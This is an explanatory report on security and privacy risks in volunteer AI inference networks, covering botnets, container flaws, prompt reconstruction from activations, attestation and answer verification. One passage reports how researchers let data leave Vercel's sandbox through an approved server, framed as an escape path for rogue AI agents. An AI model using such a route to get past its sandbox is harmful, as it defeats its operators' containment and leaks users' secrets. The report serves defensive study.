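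Criminals use similar methods. *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (Krebs, 2026) describes malware that made millions of TV boxes relay other people's internet traffic over four years. It registered each box, kept an encrypted connection open for long periods, and opened tunnels through that connection on demand. A volunteer who looked only at the router's list of connections would struggle to tell this malware from an honest coordinator's software.

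The risk of joining an overlay depends mainly on what it carries. If it carries only messages for the inference engine, other members can attack the engine, perhaps through a flaw like ShadowMQ, but cannot directly reach anything else. Some overlays give the computer a virtual network card. Members can then try to connect to every program that accepts connections through that card, including file sharing, unless a firewall blocks them. If the volunteer's computer also forwards traffic from the overlay to the home network, members can reach the laptop at 192.168.1.20 as well. Direct connections also reveal the volunteer's home internet address to other members.

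### Allowlists and their limits

An outbound allowlist names the destinations that a job may contact and blocks everything else. This is safer than a list of forbidden destinations, because a destination omitted by mistake is blocked rather than left reachable. An allowlist suits inference well, since the client may need to contact only the coordinator and a server that supplies models. It is much less practical on a network like Salad, where customers' programs may have good reasons to contact almost any website.

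Filtering by numerical address is the simplest method, but large online services change their addresses often and share them with other customers. Many filters therefore check names instead. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name into an address, and the name's owner chooses that address. An attacker can register a harmless-looking name and point it at a private address such as 192.168.1.20. A filter that blocks private addresses only when they appear as numbers will let the name through. To prevent this, the filter has to look up the name itself, check the address, and connect to that same address, because another lookup might return a different one.

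An encrypted web connection usually begins with the server's name in readable form, so a filter can check the name without decrypting anything. But the job writes that name, and it can give an approved one while connecting to a different server. A filter can also check the server's certificate, a signed file that links a name to a key. This helps confirm which server the job has reached, but not what that server will do with the data it receives.

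Researchers at the security startup AIR exploited this last gap in Vercel Sandbox, a service from the cloud company whose contest produced PwnEscape. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they sent a specially made certificate to an approved server. While handling the certificate, the approved server sent a request containing data from the sandbox to a forbidden server that the researchers controlled. The sandbox's filter didn't block the request because the sandbox itself never communicated with the forbidden server.

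AIR published its findings on October 12, 2026. It had found no evidence of real attacks but could not rule them out, and Vercel had told the researchers that it needed time to fix the flaw. The flaw let data leave the sandbox over the network, but no code reached the host. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman nonetheless describes it as a way for an AI agent to escape the sandbox. On a volunteer's machine, a similar flaw would mainly threaten the requester's secrets, such as passwords included in a job, and would not by itself help the job reach the laptop.

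### Docker Desktop's control interface

CVE-2025-9074, a flaw in Docker Desktop, gave containers network access that could lead to an escape. Containers should not be able to send commands to the Docker Engine, Docker's background service. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9074 (GCVE-0-2025-9074)* (2025) reports that any Linux container in Docker Desktop could reach the engine at 192.168.65.7, port 2375, on Docker's internal network. The engine required no password, according to security researcher Felix Boulet's findings, summarised in ThaiCERT's *Docker Releases Patch for CVE-2025-9074 Vulnerability in Docker Desktop* (2025).

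On a Windows PC, a malicious container could use this connection to create a new container with the Windows drive attached, then read files such as the volunteer's tax return through it. This didn't require exploiting a memory error in the kernel or hypervisor. The flaw was less serious on a Mac, where the UAE Cyber Security Council says an attacker could control other containers and change Docker's settings. ThaiCERT rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Docker fixed it in version 4.44.3 on August 20, 2025.

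Careful owners were vulnerable too. The flaw worked whether or not they had turned on Docker Desktop's option to open the engine to network connections. Docker says that Enhanced Container Isolation, an extra protection for business customers, did not stop it either. A Windows firewall rule blocking private addresses would probably not have helped, because the container and the engine both ran inside Docker's hidden Linux VM and traffic between them did not have to pass through Windows. No public report links the flaw to a volunteer network, but Windows users who ran strangers' containers in Docker Desktop would have been at risk until they updated.

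### Kimwolf and residential proxies

Criminals have already infected devices behind home routers on a very large scale through residential proxy services, which sell access to household internet connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary home. Whittaker (2026), in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, finds proxy software in streaming boxes, phone apps, browser extensions and pirated games, and many owners don't know it is there.

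A customer of a proxy service names a destination, and software on a home device opens the connection and passes data back and forth. VirtualBox's NAT does much the same for a job. Both can expose the home network, because a connection opened from inside the home can reach a laptop at 192.168.1.20 as easily as a website.

Most proxy services blocked requests for private addresses. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the operators of Kimwolf, a botnet (a group of devices under criminals' remote control), got around this with the DNS trick described above. They used domain names that pointed to private addresses, or to 0.0.0.0, which led back to the device running the proxy software. They then looked for Android Debug Bridge, a tool manufacturers use to test devices. Many cheap TV boxes ship with it turned on, and it lets anyone who can connect install software without a password.

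Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security company Synthient, traced the infections to the proxy services. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* puts Kimwolf at more than two million devices. Synthient counted about 12 million internet addresses a week, but that greatly overstates the number of devices because a home's internet address changes often. The main source of infections was IPIDEA, a Chinese service that advertised more than 100 million home connections. Synthient found that 67% of the Android devices in IPIDEA's pool would accept commands without a password, and that Kimwolf reached new ones within minutes. The botnet shrank to almost nothing after authorities or companies shut down some of its control servers, then grew back to two million devices in a couple of days.

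Brundage warned 11 proxy companies on December 17, 2025. IPIDEA blamed an old module used for testing and debugging, and on December 28 it blocked access to local networks and to dozens of sensitive ports. Oxylabs, another proxy company, also fixed the flaw but said it had no sign that Kimwolf had used its network.

It is less clear how often Kimwolf spread from the proxy device to others in the same home. At least six of the nine destinations that Synthient lists for Kimwolf's scans led back to the proxy device. Krebs on Security gives a hypothetical example in which a guest's phone secretly runs proxy software and the host family's photo frame and TV box become infected. Spur, a company that tracks proxies, tested IPIDEA and its resellers and confirmed that such a route existed, because customers had unfiltered access to home networks.

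The problem continued after IPIDEA's fix. In February 2026, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, found a new version of Kimwolf that relied on separate programs to infect devices. On March 19, the United States, Canada and Germany took down the control systems of Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security. In July, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) described action against NetNut, a service that had at least two million devices and that attackers had also used to spread botnets. Security companies have linked NetNut to the Popa malware.

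### Lending a connection and running inference

Google warns people to be very wary of apps that pay for "unused bandwidth". The offer sounds much like a volunteer AI network's, but lending bandwidth can let strangers send traffic through the owner's home connection, as Corrons and Rubín (2026) point out in *Your IP, Their Traffic*. When Synthient connected to one bandwidth-sharing service that Kimwolf's operators had installed on infected devices, it received a flood of attempts to log in to email servers and popular websites with stolen passwords. Websites may respond by blocking the household, and investigators may trace the traffic to the owner.

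In prompt-only inference, the requester uses the volunteer's GPU but does not choose which network addresses the device connects to. A Kimwolf operator could not connect to a volunteer's TV box by buying prompts, however many they bought, unless they also found a flaw in the inference engine or a feature that fetches web addresses.

Once a network runs customers' own programs, this difference largely disappears. A container with ordinary internet access can do what a proxy customer did, including scanning the home network for devices that need no password. It can also relay traffic for other people. Kimwolf's victims were mostly owners of TV boxes, not AI volunteers, but the botnet shows the danger of letting strangers send connections through millions of homes when the filter meant to confine them has a gap.

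*Residential AI Data Centers* (Saquella, 2026) argues that a commercial server on a home network is inherently risky unless strict controls separate it from everything else. It cites earlier attacks on cameras and business software, but none on a home AI network. Kimwolf is better evidence for this concern, at least where customers control the server's connections.

### AI servers open to the internet

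Outsiders can also reach an inference engine without joining any network if its owner leaves it open. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, listens by default on 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself, so it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. If the owner changes that setting to 0.0.0.0, Ollama accepts connections through all the computer's network cards.

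*Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day search for open Ollama servers by the internet-scanning company Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. They made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. About 23,000 persistent servers produced most of the activity, while 36% of the servers appeared only once. Anyone who finds an open server can usually run prompts on it for free, while its owner pays for the electricity.

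The study does not show how many of these servers were in people's homes. One classification put 56% on fixed-line networks, which include home internet providers. Another put 32% on telecom and residential networks, and a sizeable share of servers fitted no category. SentinelLABS says that changing one setting exposes Ollama to the internet. That is true of a rented server with a public address, but a home router would normally still block outsiders unless the owner had also forwarded a port. In a typical home, the change mainly opens Ollama to the household's other devices and to any job in a VM that can reach those devices.

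More than 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, and SentinelLABS considers tools combined with open access the most serious risk it found. The figure probably overstates the danger, because Ollama lists tool calling as a capability when the installed model supports it. If a stranger gets a model to write a tool call such as "delete these files", the call has no effect unless a program acts on it. The scan could not show how many servers had such a program attached.

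Open Ollama servers are misconfigured, because someone changed a default setting that blocked outside connections. CVE-2025-9074 was a boundary failure, because Docker Desktop's barrier did not work even with the right settings. Kimwolf depended on both kinds of failure, a faulty filter at the proxy company and TV boxes that manufacturers had shipped with a testing tool left on. A job that reaches the laptop through ordinary NAT is neither, because nobody had set a rule against it.

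Docker's users needed an update, because no setting would have protected them without it. Updating Ollama doesn't protect an owner who has opened it to the internet, because the new version will normally keep the old setting. A volunteer network's client could cause the same exposure by starting its inference engine on 0.0.0.0 instead of 127.0.0.1, even if the volunteer had changed no settings.

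## Can the volunteer read other people's prompts?

A volunteer can usually read other people's prompts unless the network takes special measures to prevent it. Encryption in transit stops an internet provider, or a neighbour on the same Wi-Fi, from reading a prompt on its way to the volunteer's machine. But that machine has to decrypt the prompt before the model can process it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that inference needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with data that stays encrypted, could in theory avoid this, but the paper describes it as too immature for AI inference. Cryptographers are still working on the problem, including Gupta, Katz and Miers in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (2026).

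Reading the prompt takes little skill. An owner with administrator rights can normally copy the inference engine's memory while it runs, or attach a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its data. If the engine is open source, the owner can add a line that saves every prompt to a file. None of this requires a security flaw. If the operating system blocks these methods, the owner can try starting the computer with an altered system, or open the case and connect equipment to the memory chips.

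A cloud company's staff could also read prompts, but they work under contracts and can lose their jobs, whereas the requester doesn't know who the volunteer is. BeeNet at least lets requesters decide in advance whether to accept this risk.

### Why splitting the model doesn't hide the text

In a network that splits a model across several devices, most volunteers receive lists of numbers instead of words. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of AI on personal and other local devices, warns that these numbers are a valuable target for attackers, even though they appear to disguise the text. Borzunov and colleagues, who developed Petals, name the privacy of data processed by outside peers as a limitation of their system.

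Each device in the chain handles the whole prompt, not a fragment of it. The requester's computer first looks up every token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token the model knows. Call the row for the *i*th token *b*ᵢ. A device that receives the output of the first *m* layers gets, for each position *i*, the list

*e*ᵢ = *f*(*b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ᵢ),

where *f* stands for those *m* layers. A prompt of 500 tokens therefore gives every device 500 lists, even if four devices share the model. The model's answer is exposed too, because each new token goes back through the chain to produce the next one.

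The owner of the first device in a Petals chain can recover the prompt with a simple lookup. The requester's computer runs no layers, so the first device receives the rows *b*ᵢ themselves. An open model's table is public, so the owner can compare each row with the table's entries (50,257 for the older model GPT-2) and read off the tokens.

Recovering the prompt is harder for devices further along the chain, but Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) showed in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* that it is feasible. They compared two sentences that were identical except that one mentioned a dog and the other a cat. After the model's first layer, the activations differed far more at the position of the changed word than at any later position. The activations at each position mostly reflect the token there, and activations for the same token tend to form clusters.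 An attacker can therefore identify the tokens one by one instead of reconstructing the whole sentence, and a mistake in one word hardly affects the others.

The attacker joins the network as both a requester and a volunteer, submits text, and records the activations that reach their volunteer machine. They use these pairs of text and activations to train a small program to recognise tokens, then run it on the activations from strangers' prompts. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the layers on other people's machines. They also don't change any results, so the requester gets a correct answer and has no reason to suspect anything.

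Luo and colleagues tested three versions of the attack on models including Llama-3.2, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2:

| How much text the attacker can send | Sample text the attacker has | Accuracy of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Similar to the victims' prompts | Over 90% |
| Unlimited | From a different source | Over 90% |
| Limited | None | Usually over 50% |

The first two versions fit Petals well because it sets no limit on queries. The third suits a service that charges for each request. That version first guesses the main words of the prompt from the clusters, then searches for likely words to fill the gaps. Even a half-correct guess could reveal the prompt's subject or a name in it.

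A real volunteer could probably do better, because Luo and colleagues assumed the attacker did not know the model's weights. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out that distributed networks mostly run open models, so an attacker can usually get the weights. It also considers an attacker at the end of the chain who tries to work out the prompt from a single output.

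*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) argues that requesters should not rely on running the first layers of a model on their own devices and sending out only deeper activations, although Luo and colleagues found that later layers reveal less than early ones. An attacker with the model's weights can search for the embeddings that would have produced the observed activations, then pick the closest token for each. An attacker without the weights can train a translation model to turn the activations back into the prompt. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the translation method scored 81.6 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing words.

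A mathematical result also casts doubt on whether depth will protect prompts. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof that no two different prompts produce the same sequence of activations at a model's last layer. Those activations therefore still contain the information needed to recover the exact text, although extracting it may take a lot of computation.

Adding random noise to the activations is a possible defence, but noise that hides the prompt can also spoil the answer. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes ActInv, an attack that recovers text accurately even from heavily altered activations. It also proposes PriPert, which chooses noise to disrupt such attacks while keeping the model useful. All of these results come from experiments, not from detected cases of volunteers reading strangers' prompts, which would leave few traces.

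### LeftoverLocals

Another program on the same computer could also read activations. In 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. A GPU has a small area of fast "local memory" for work in progress. The affected GPUs did not clear it between programs, so a program could read what the previous one had left there.

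Sorensen and Khlaaf used data leaked by an AMD gaming card to reproduce the answers of a model running in llama.cpp. Their program ran in a separate process or container from the model. It collected the activations entering the model's last layer, then ran that layer itself with the published weights. The card leaked about 181 MB for each query to a model with seven billion parameters.

The flaw threatened volunteers as well as requesters. On a network that runs customers' programs, a malicious job with access to an affected GPU could have read the volunteer's conversation with a local chatbot. A container would not have prevented this, because the leak was inside the GPU that both programs shared. A requester who could only send prompts could not have carried out this attack.

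Apple fixed the flaw in its M3 and A17 chips and in some older devices, but an M2 MacBook Air was still vulnerable at the time of disclosure. Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for some products. AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory between programs, but left it off by default. Tests found no leak on Nvidia's GPUs, which most commercial networks prefer.

### How Darkbloom tries to keep the owner out

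Darkbloom runs each model on a single Mac and tries to stop that Mac's owner from looking at the prompt. The current design has several parts:

1. **A hardened process.** The program that decrypts the prompt tells macOS to refuse debuggers. It also blocks tools that read its memory or insert code, and turns off the memory copies that a system may save after a crash. The launch version ran the inference engine inside this same process, so the owner could not intercept the prompt on its way from one program to another.
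2. **System Integrity Protection (SIP).** This macOS feature stops even an administrator from altering core system files or overriding the process's protections. The owner has to restart the Mac to turn SIP off, which ends the process, and Darkbloom's program refuses to serve requests without it.
3. **An approved build.** The coordinator compares the program's hash with those of the versions it accepts.
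4. **A hardware key.** The Mac generates a secret key in its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that never releases the key, and uses it to sign evidence about the Mac.
5. **Repeated challenges.** According to Darkbloom's *Trust levels*, the coordinator checks every five minutes that SIP is on and that Secure Boot, which verifies the system software at startup, is enabled. A Mac that fails receives no more prompts.

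Critics noticed that the third part had a weakness at launch. The program reported its own hash, so an owner could alter the program and still have it report the approved hash. The Secure Enclave could show that a genuine Mac had signed the report, but not which program had requested the signature. Apple had a system for checking this on iPhones, App Attest, but did not yet offer it on Macs.

Apple brought App Attest to the Mac with macOS 27, and Darkbloom now requires it for new volunteers. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes the process. The app asks for a key pair, and the private key stays in the Secure Enclave. The coordinator sends a random challenge, which prevents the Mac from reusing an old reply. Apple's server then checks data from the device and issues a certificate that links the key to the app and its developer. For later checks, the Mac uses the key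 to sign each new challenge, along with a counter that must increase each time.

On a Mac, App Attest also ties the key to a policy that requires SIP and the strictest startup setting. If an owner turned SIP off, altered Darkbloom's program and re-signed it under another developer's name, the attestation would, according to Apple, show that SIP was off and might also show the new name. The coordinator could then reject that Mac. This answers the main criticism of the launch version.

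One developer asked in Apple Developer Forums' *App Attest & DeviceCheck* whether the Secure Enclave enforces the SIP requirement or App Attest only reports the result of a software check. An owner who had already taken control of macOS might be able to falsify a software check. According to Apple's presentation, the Secure Enclave enforces the requirement.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation shows that Apple vouched for a key held by an approved program on a real Mac with certain protections turned on. Darkbloom states that attestation does not prove that the Mac calculated the answer correctly, that it has the memory and chip it reports, or that the program erased the prompt afterwards.

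It also assumes that macOS has no flaw the owner can exploit. A kernel bug might let the owner read the process's memory even with SIP on and every check passing. The owner already has an account on the machine, an administrator's password and unlimited time, which a remote hacker would normally have to work to get.

A volunteer could also use a genuine copy of the program to produce attestations for an altered one. In *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, Lou asked Apple about this, and an Apple engineer described a device set up to produce real attestations and pass them to false copies elsewhere. A false copy cannot use the genuine copy's key, so it would need the genuine device for each new challenge. Apple gives developers an approximate count of the keys an app has created on one device in the past 30 days, which may reveal a device that produces attestations for many others.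 Darkbloom treats its continuing checks of Apple's receipts as separate from its decision to send prompts to a Mac.

The coordinator can read prompts without attacking anything. Darkbloom says that the coordinator decrypts each request in memory to route and bill it, then encrypts it for the chosen Mac. The coordinator does not store the text, but it records the requester's account, the model, the number of tokens and the Mac that did the work. A requester can also encrypt the prompt separately for the coordinator. Darkbloom's *Settings* shows that its website does this for chats, but requests from customers' own programs get only the usual web encryption unless the customer adds the separate encryption.

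Darkbloom has not updated its public claims to match this description. Its website says that neither the coordinator nor the volunteer's Mac should get a usable view of the prompt, and the news site AI Beat (2026) reported that the coordinator forwards requests without decrypting them. In an earlier version of its documentation, Darkbloom claimed that physically probing the memory chips was the only attack left. The current documentation says that the system is not end-to-end encrypted and that the protections do not make the owner "cryptographically unable" to read the process. The newer account is more believable because it is more detailed and less flattering to the company.

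| Who might read a prompt | How | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The Mac's owner | Exploit a flaw in macOS | Apple's security updates |
| The Mac's owner | Probe the memory chips | They are in the same package as the processor |
| The Mac's owner | Use a genuine copy to vouch for an altered one | App Attest and the coordinator's checks |
| Eigen Labs, or an intruder in its systems | Read the coordinator's memory or approve a program that saves prompts | Company policy and internal security |

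A requester can do little to check any of this independently. Darkbloom reports which Mac produced each answer and how that Mac was verified, but this information comes from the coordinator and isn't signed by Apple, so requesters have to trust the coordinator. Under the previous system, Darkbloom told requesters that they could check Apple's certificates themselves. It now withholds the certificates to protect volunteers' privacy, because they contain the Mac's serial number and another permanent device identifier.

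### Trusted execution environments on servers

Data centres have stronger hardware for this purpose. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area where a program can process data that the rest of the computer cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a TEE: the hardware stops even the operating system's kernel from accessing its memory, debugging is off, and it can provide evidence of which code it is running (attestation). Some TEEs protect a single program, while others protect a whole VM, which can run ordinary software without changes, according to the hosting company Tinfoil (2025).

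Unlike an ordinary VM, a TEE protects the program inside it from the host. In Darkbloom, a Mac's Secure Enclave protects only keys. The prompt and the model stay in the Mac's ordinary memory, where only macOS's software rules stop the owner from accessing them.

The GPU has to be part of a server's TEE, or the prompt would be exposed as soon as it left the main processor. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, supports this directly. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a private chat system that uses an H100. The user's computer checks the GPU's attestation, agrees on a temporary key with the TEE, and sends a prompt that only the TEE can decrypt. With a model of about 32 billion parameters and prompts of around 8,000 tokens, the protection added less than 1% to the delay. The software is an unaudited prototype, but the result suggests that speed is no longer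 a major objection.

Volunteers cannot simply copy this design. Nvidia doesn't offer the feature on its GeForce gaming cards, and AMD's VM encryption is for its server processors. Server TEEs also rely on the data centre to keep attackers away from the machine. In TEE.fail, an attack that researchers disclosed in October 2025, the attacker connects a device to a server's memory, observes the encrypted traffic and works out secret keys. The cloud company Phala (2025) said its customers were safe because the attack requires physical access, but acknowledged that attestation alone does not prove where a machine is. A volunteer with such a server at home would have the physical access that the attack needs.

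Even a locked data centre does not remove every risk. *Fabricked* (2026) describes a way to defeat SEV-SNP, the TEE in AMD's server processors, using software alone. An attacker who controls the software that starts the server can misdirect some memory traffic, which corrupts a table the TEE's protection depends on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious cloud host could then read and change the protected memory, and forge the attestation that customers rely on. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025.

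This affects how much trust Darkbloom's coordinator deserves, because it runs in a Google Cloud VM with AMD's memory encryption. Darkbloom's earlier documentation named SEV-SNP. The current version mentions only SEV, which may be shorthand or may mean AMD's older, weaker protection. A critic also found project documents that named Intel's technology instead, and could not find any public attestation for the coordinator. Either way, the encryption is meant to keep Google out and does not stop Eigen Labs from changing the coordinator's software.

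In its earlier claims, Darkbloom compared itself to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from iPhones and Macs. Private Cloud Compute uses similar security hardware, but Apple owns and guards the machines. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) cautions that even there, attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. Darkbloom's requesters depend on Apple in the same way, but the computer handling their prompts is in a stranger's home.

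### When the owner cannot look inside

The protections that hide prompts from the volunteer also hide the program's activity. A Darkbloom volunteer cannot attach a debugger to see which files the process has read, or copy its memory to find out what it is doing. If a harmful update collected the volunteer's documents, these protections would make the theft harder to investigate.

The approved list of builds creates a similar conflict. BOINC volunteers who distrust the official program can compile their own. A Darkbloom volunteer can read the published source code, but the coordinator will not send public work to a version that the volunteer has changed or compiled. This restriction is necessary because a volunteer could otherwise add a line of code that saves every prompt, but it also means that volunteers have to run Eigen Labs' build or leave the network.

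The coordinator requires fresh proof of the Mac's condition every few minutes, but the volunteer gets no comparable proof that the coordinator is running the software Darkbloom says it runs, or that the next update will be harmless. At launch, Darkbloom also required volunteers to enrol in device management, which companies use to control employees' computers. Some Mac owners refused because they feared losing control of their machines, although one critic who examined the permissions found them fairly narrow. Darkbloom has since dropped the requirement.

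Some measures protect both the volunteer and the person who sent the prompt. SIP helps hide the prompt and makes it harder for malware to alter the volunteer's system. A sandbox can also block inspection from outside while restricting what the program inside can reach, as Android's protected VMs do.

Darkbloom applies part of this idea to its CI jobs. It says these jobs run in a VM with encrypted disk writes, no shared folders and no network card, and that their traffic leaves through Darkbloom's gateway. If Apple's hypervisor works and Darkbloom has set up the VM as described, the VM has no direct route to the volunteer's files or home network, and the volunteer can know this without reading the customer's code. For inference, Darkbloom describes a hardened process instead of a VM. Hardening protects the process from the volunteer, but it doesn't by itself restrict the process's access to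 the volunteer's files.

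## How can a network tell that the right model was run?

A requester normally can't tell from a fluent answer which model produced it. Attestation verifies only the program on the device, so the network has to check the work as well.

### How a device can cheat

Besides swapping in a smaller model, a device can run the right one but store its numbers less precisely, which saves memory and electricity but makes the answers slightly worse. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes other tricks, such as removing some of the weights or adding hidden instructions to the prompt. A device can also stop early and return a shortened answer. *DeServe* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who claims to have a GPU but uses a cheap processor to send back meaningless values in the correct format.

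Paid volunteers have a reason to take such shortcuts, because they keep whatever they save on electricity. Lin and Zhang cite research that found paid online services making false claims about their models, though those services were not run by home volunteers.

A volunteer who wants to cause harm can run the right model and then change a web address or a line of code in its answer. Malware on an honest volunteer's computer could do the same without the owner knowing.

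A check can show that an answer is wrong but not why, and the cause can be an accident. For example, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that made its models' answers noticeably worse for weeks before anyone found it.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and it rounds to 1,000 again after adding the other 4. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

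A GPU adds thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many requests it is handling. Because the GPU rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different total. That can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on the same engine, produced 80 different answers, even though the engine always chose the most likely token rather than sampling at random.

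*EigenAI* (2026) reports that machines can give identical answers if they all have the same type of GPU, driver and software libraries. A data centre can arrange that, but a volunteer network would have to turn away many of its members or sort them into groups with matching hardware.

### Repeated jobs and spot checks

Older volunteer computing projects often ran each job twice and compared the results. This uses at least half of the donated computing time for checking, and more when the results differ and a third computer has to run the job. BOINC lets projects send the copies only to similar computers, so that rounding differences don't look like cheating. It can also stop repeating most jobs for volunteers whose past results have been reliable.

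Spot checks use less computing power because the project repeats only a random sample of jobs, or mixes in some whose answers it already knows. If it checks each job with probability *p*, the chance that a volunteer gets away with *n* false results is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a checking rate of 1%, a volunteer who returns 300 false results has only a 5% chance of escaping detection.

Test questions with known answers work less well for AI, because a device that recognises a test can run the right model for it and not for other jobs. It is safer to wait for the answers before choosing which jobs to check.

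A network can also compare volunteers' answers with one another. In *Trust, but Verify*, Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) tested this for Gaia, a network of people who run models on their own computers. They put 20 factual questions to three models, 25 times each, and converted every answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The distance between different models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the typical scatter among one model's answers.

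That ratio makes the method look better than it is. The distance adds up the differences across all 1,536 numbers, while the scatter is an average for a single number. Dividing the distance by the square root of 1,536, about 39, puts both on the same scale and leaves ratios of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. Averaging 25 answers still separates the models, but a single answer is much weaker evidence. Yuan and colleagues also did not test a less precise copy of the same model, which would be harder to spot. And if most volunteers in a group cheated in the same way, the honest ones would appear to be cheating.

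### TOPLOC's fingerprints

TOPLOC, the method that Ong and colleagues developed, compares numbers from inside the model instead of the final text. It works as follows:

1. While the device writes the answer, it records the output of the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. For the model Llama 3.1 8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. It keeps the 128 largest numbers and their positions, because rounding affects large numbers least.
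3. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its coefficients. This fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full lists from 32 tokens.
4. A checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through the correct model, then compares its own 128 largest numbers with the fingerprint.

Checking an answer is much faster than writing it because a model has to write one token at a time, while a checker already has the whole text and can process all the tokens together. With a 13-billion-parameter model, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds.

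Computers store such numbers in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the rough size and a mantissa for the digits. TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents match. It made no errors in tests that included RTX 4090 gaming cards. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while adding a short instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 and using a different model produced at least 125.

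Smaller changes are harder to catch. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow gap between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model, and say that reliable detection might require the device and checker to have matching hardware. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method withstands specially designed attacks up to 48% better than the best earlier method that needs a GPU for checking.

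TOPLOC also has a more basic weakness, which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. A device can write the answer with a small model and then run the large model once over the finished text. This takes little compute, for the same reason that checking does, and it produces a genuine fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the trick works with any text, so it would also let a malicious volunteer pass off their own writing as the large model's answer.

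Their method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking how the device chose each token. An engine gives every possible token *i* a score *ℓ*ᵢ, adds some random noise *g*ᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ,

where *T*, the temperature, controls how much the randomness matters. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the device has to use a known seed, the checker can recreate the noise and work out which token should have won. It then measures how far the device's token fell short of that winner.

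Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides were honest. Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit copy of a model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, while subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000. When Karvonen and colleagues mixed different types of GPU, their standard score no longer reliably detected the smallest changes in one of the models. They tested only data-centre GPUs, so the method might need more tokens on a network of mixed gaming GPUs.

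*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC in practice to check answers from untrusted machines. The project also ran separate tests of how the tokens were chosen, and it paid only for valid batches.

All these checks require the model's weights and the readable prompt, as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes, and Token-DiFR also needs the seed. An auditor can therefore also read the requester's text. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing private data, could avoid this but are far slower. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

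### VeriLLM

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, propose having the owners of the machines check one another. Every owner pays a deposit, which they can lose for cheating. Each job then goes through these steps:

1. A scheduler randomly picks one device to do the work and several to check it, or one such group for each part of a split model. Anyone can verify that the choice was random.
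2. The working device signs a hash of its activations, so that it can't change them later.
3. The checkers run the finished text through their own copies of the same layers, compare the activations, and lock in their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.
4. A program on a blockchain, a shared public record, has each checker reveal its own numbers at randomly chosen positions. A checker who skipped the work won't have them.

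The majority decides, but a rejected device can appeal to a larger group. In one example, an accepted device earns 6 units and a rejected one loses 2. An appeal costs 8, refunded if it succeeds. Compared with accepting the verdict, a device gains 8 units if it wins an appeal and loses 8 if it fails, so appealing is worthwhile only if the device is more likely than not to win. This should encourage honest devices to appeal and discourage cheats, provided that most checkers across the network are honest.

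Wang and colleagues tested VeriLLM on ten machines, including RTX 5090 gaming cards and M4 Macs. It detected more than 99.9% of attempts to use a less precise model and more than 99.8% of forged answers, within three seconds on average. It wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs. The published comparisons cover only the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

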